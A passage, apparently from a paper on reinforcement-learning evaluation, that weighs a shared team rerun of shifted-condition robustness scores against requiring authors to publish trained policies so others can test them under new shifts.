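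A shared rerun moves the work from many authors to one team. Chen and colleagues have shown that this is feasible, with 20 methods in RobustRLlib's main test. Once a team publishes such a table, later authors who use the same settings can copy its shifted scores as they now copy nominal ones. Copying now discourages shifted tests, but it would then make them easier. Somebody would have to keep adding new methods, though, and any tuning mistake would spread to every paper that copies the scores.

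Publishing trained policies is probably the best first step. The policies already exist when authors submit a paper, so a conference could require them without requiring new training. Other researchers would then only need to run the episodes to test old methods under new shifts, as long as the authors also published the code that prepares the observations. Authors might still resist, because anyone could look for the conditions under which their policies fail.
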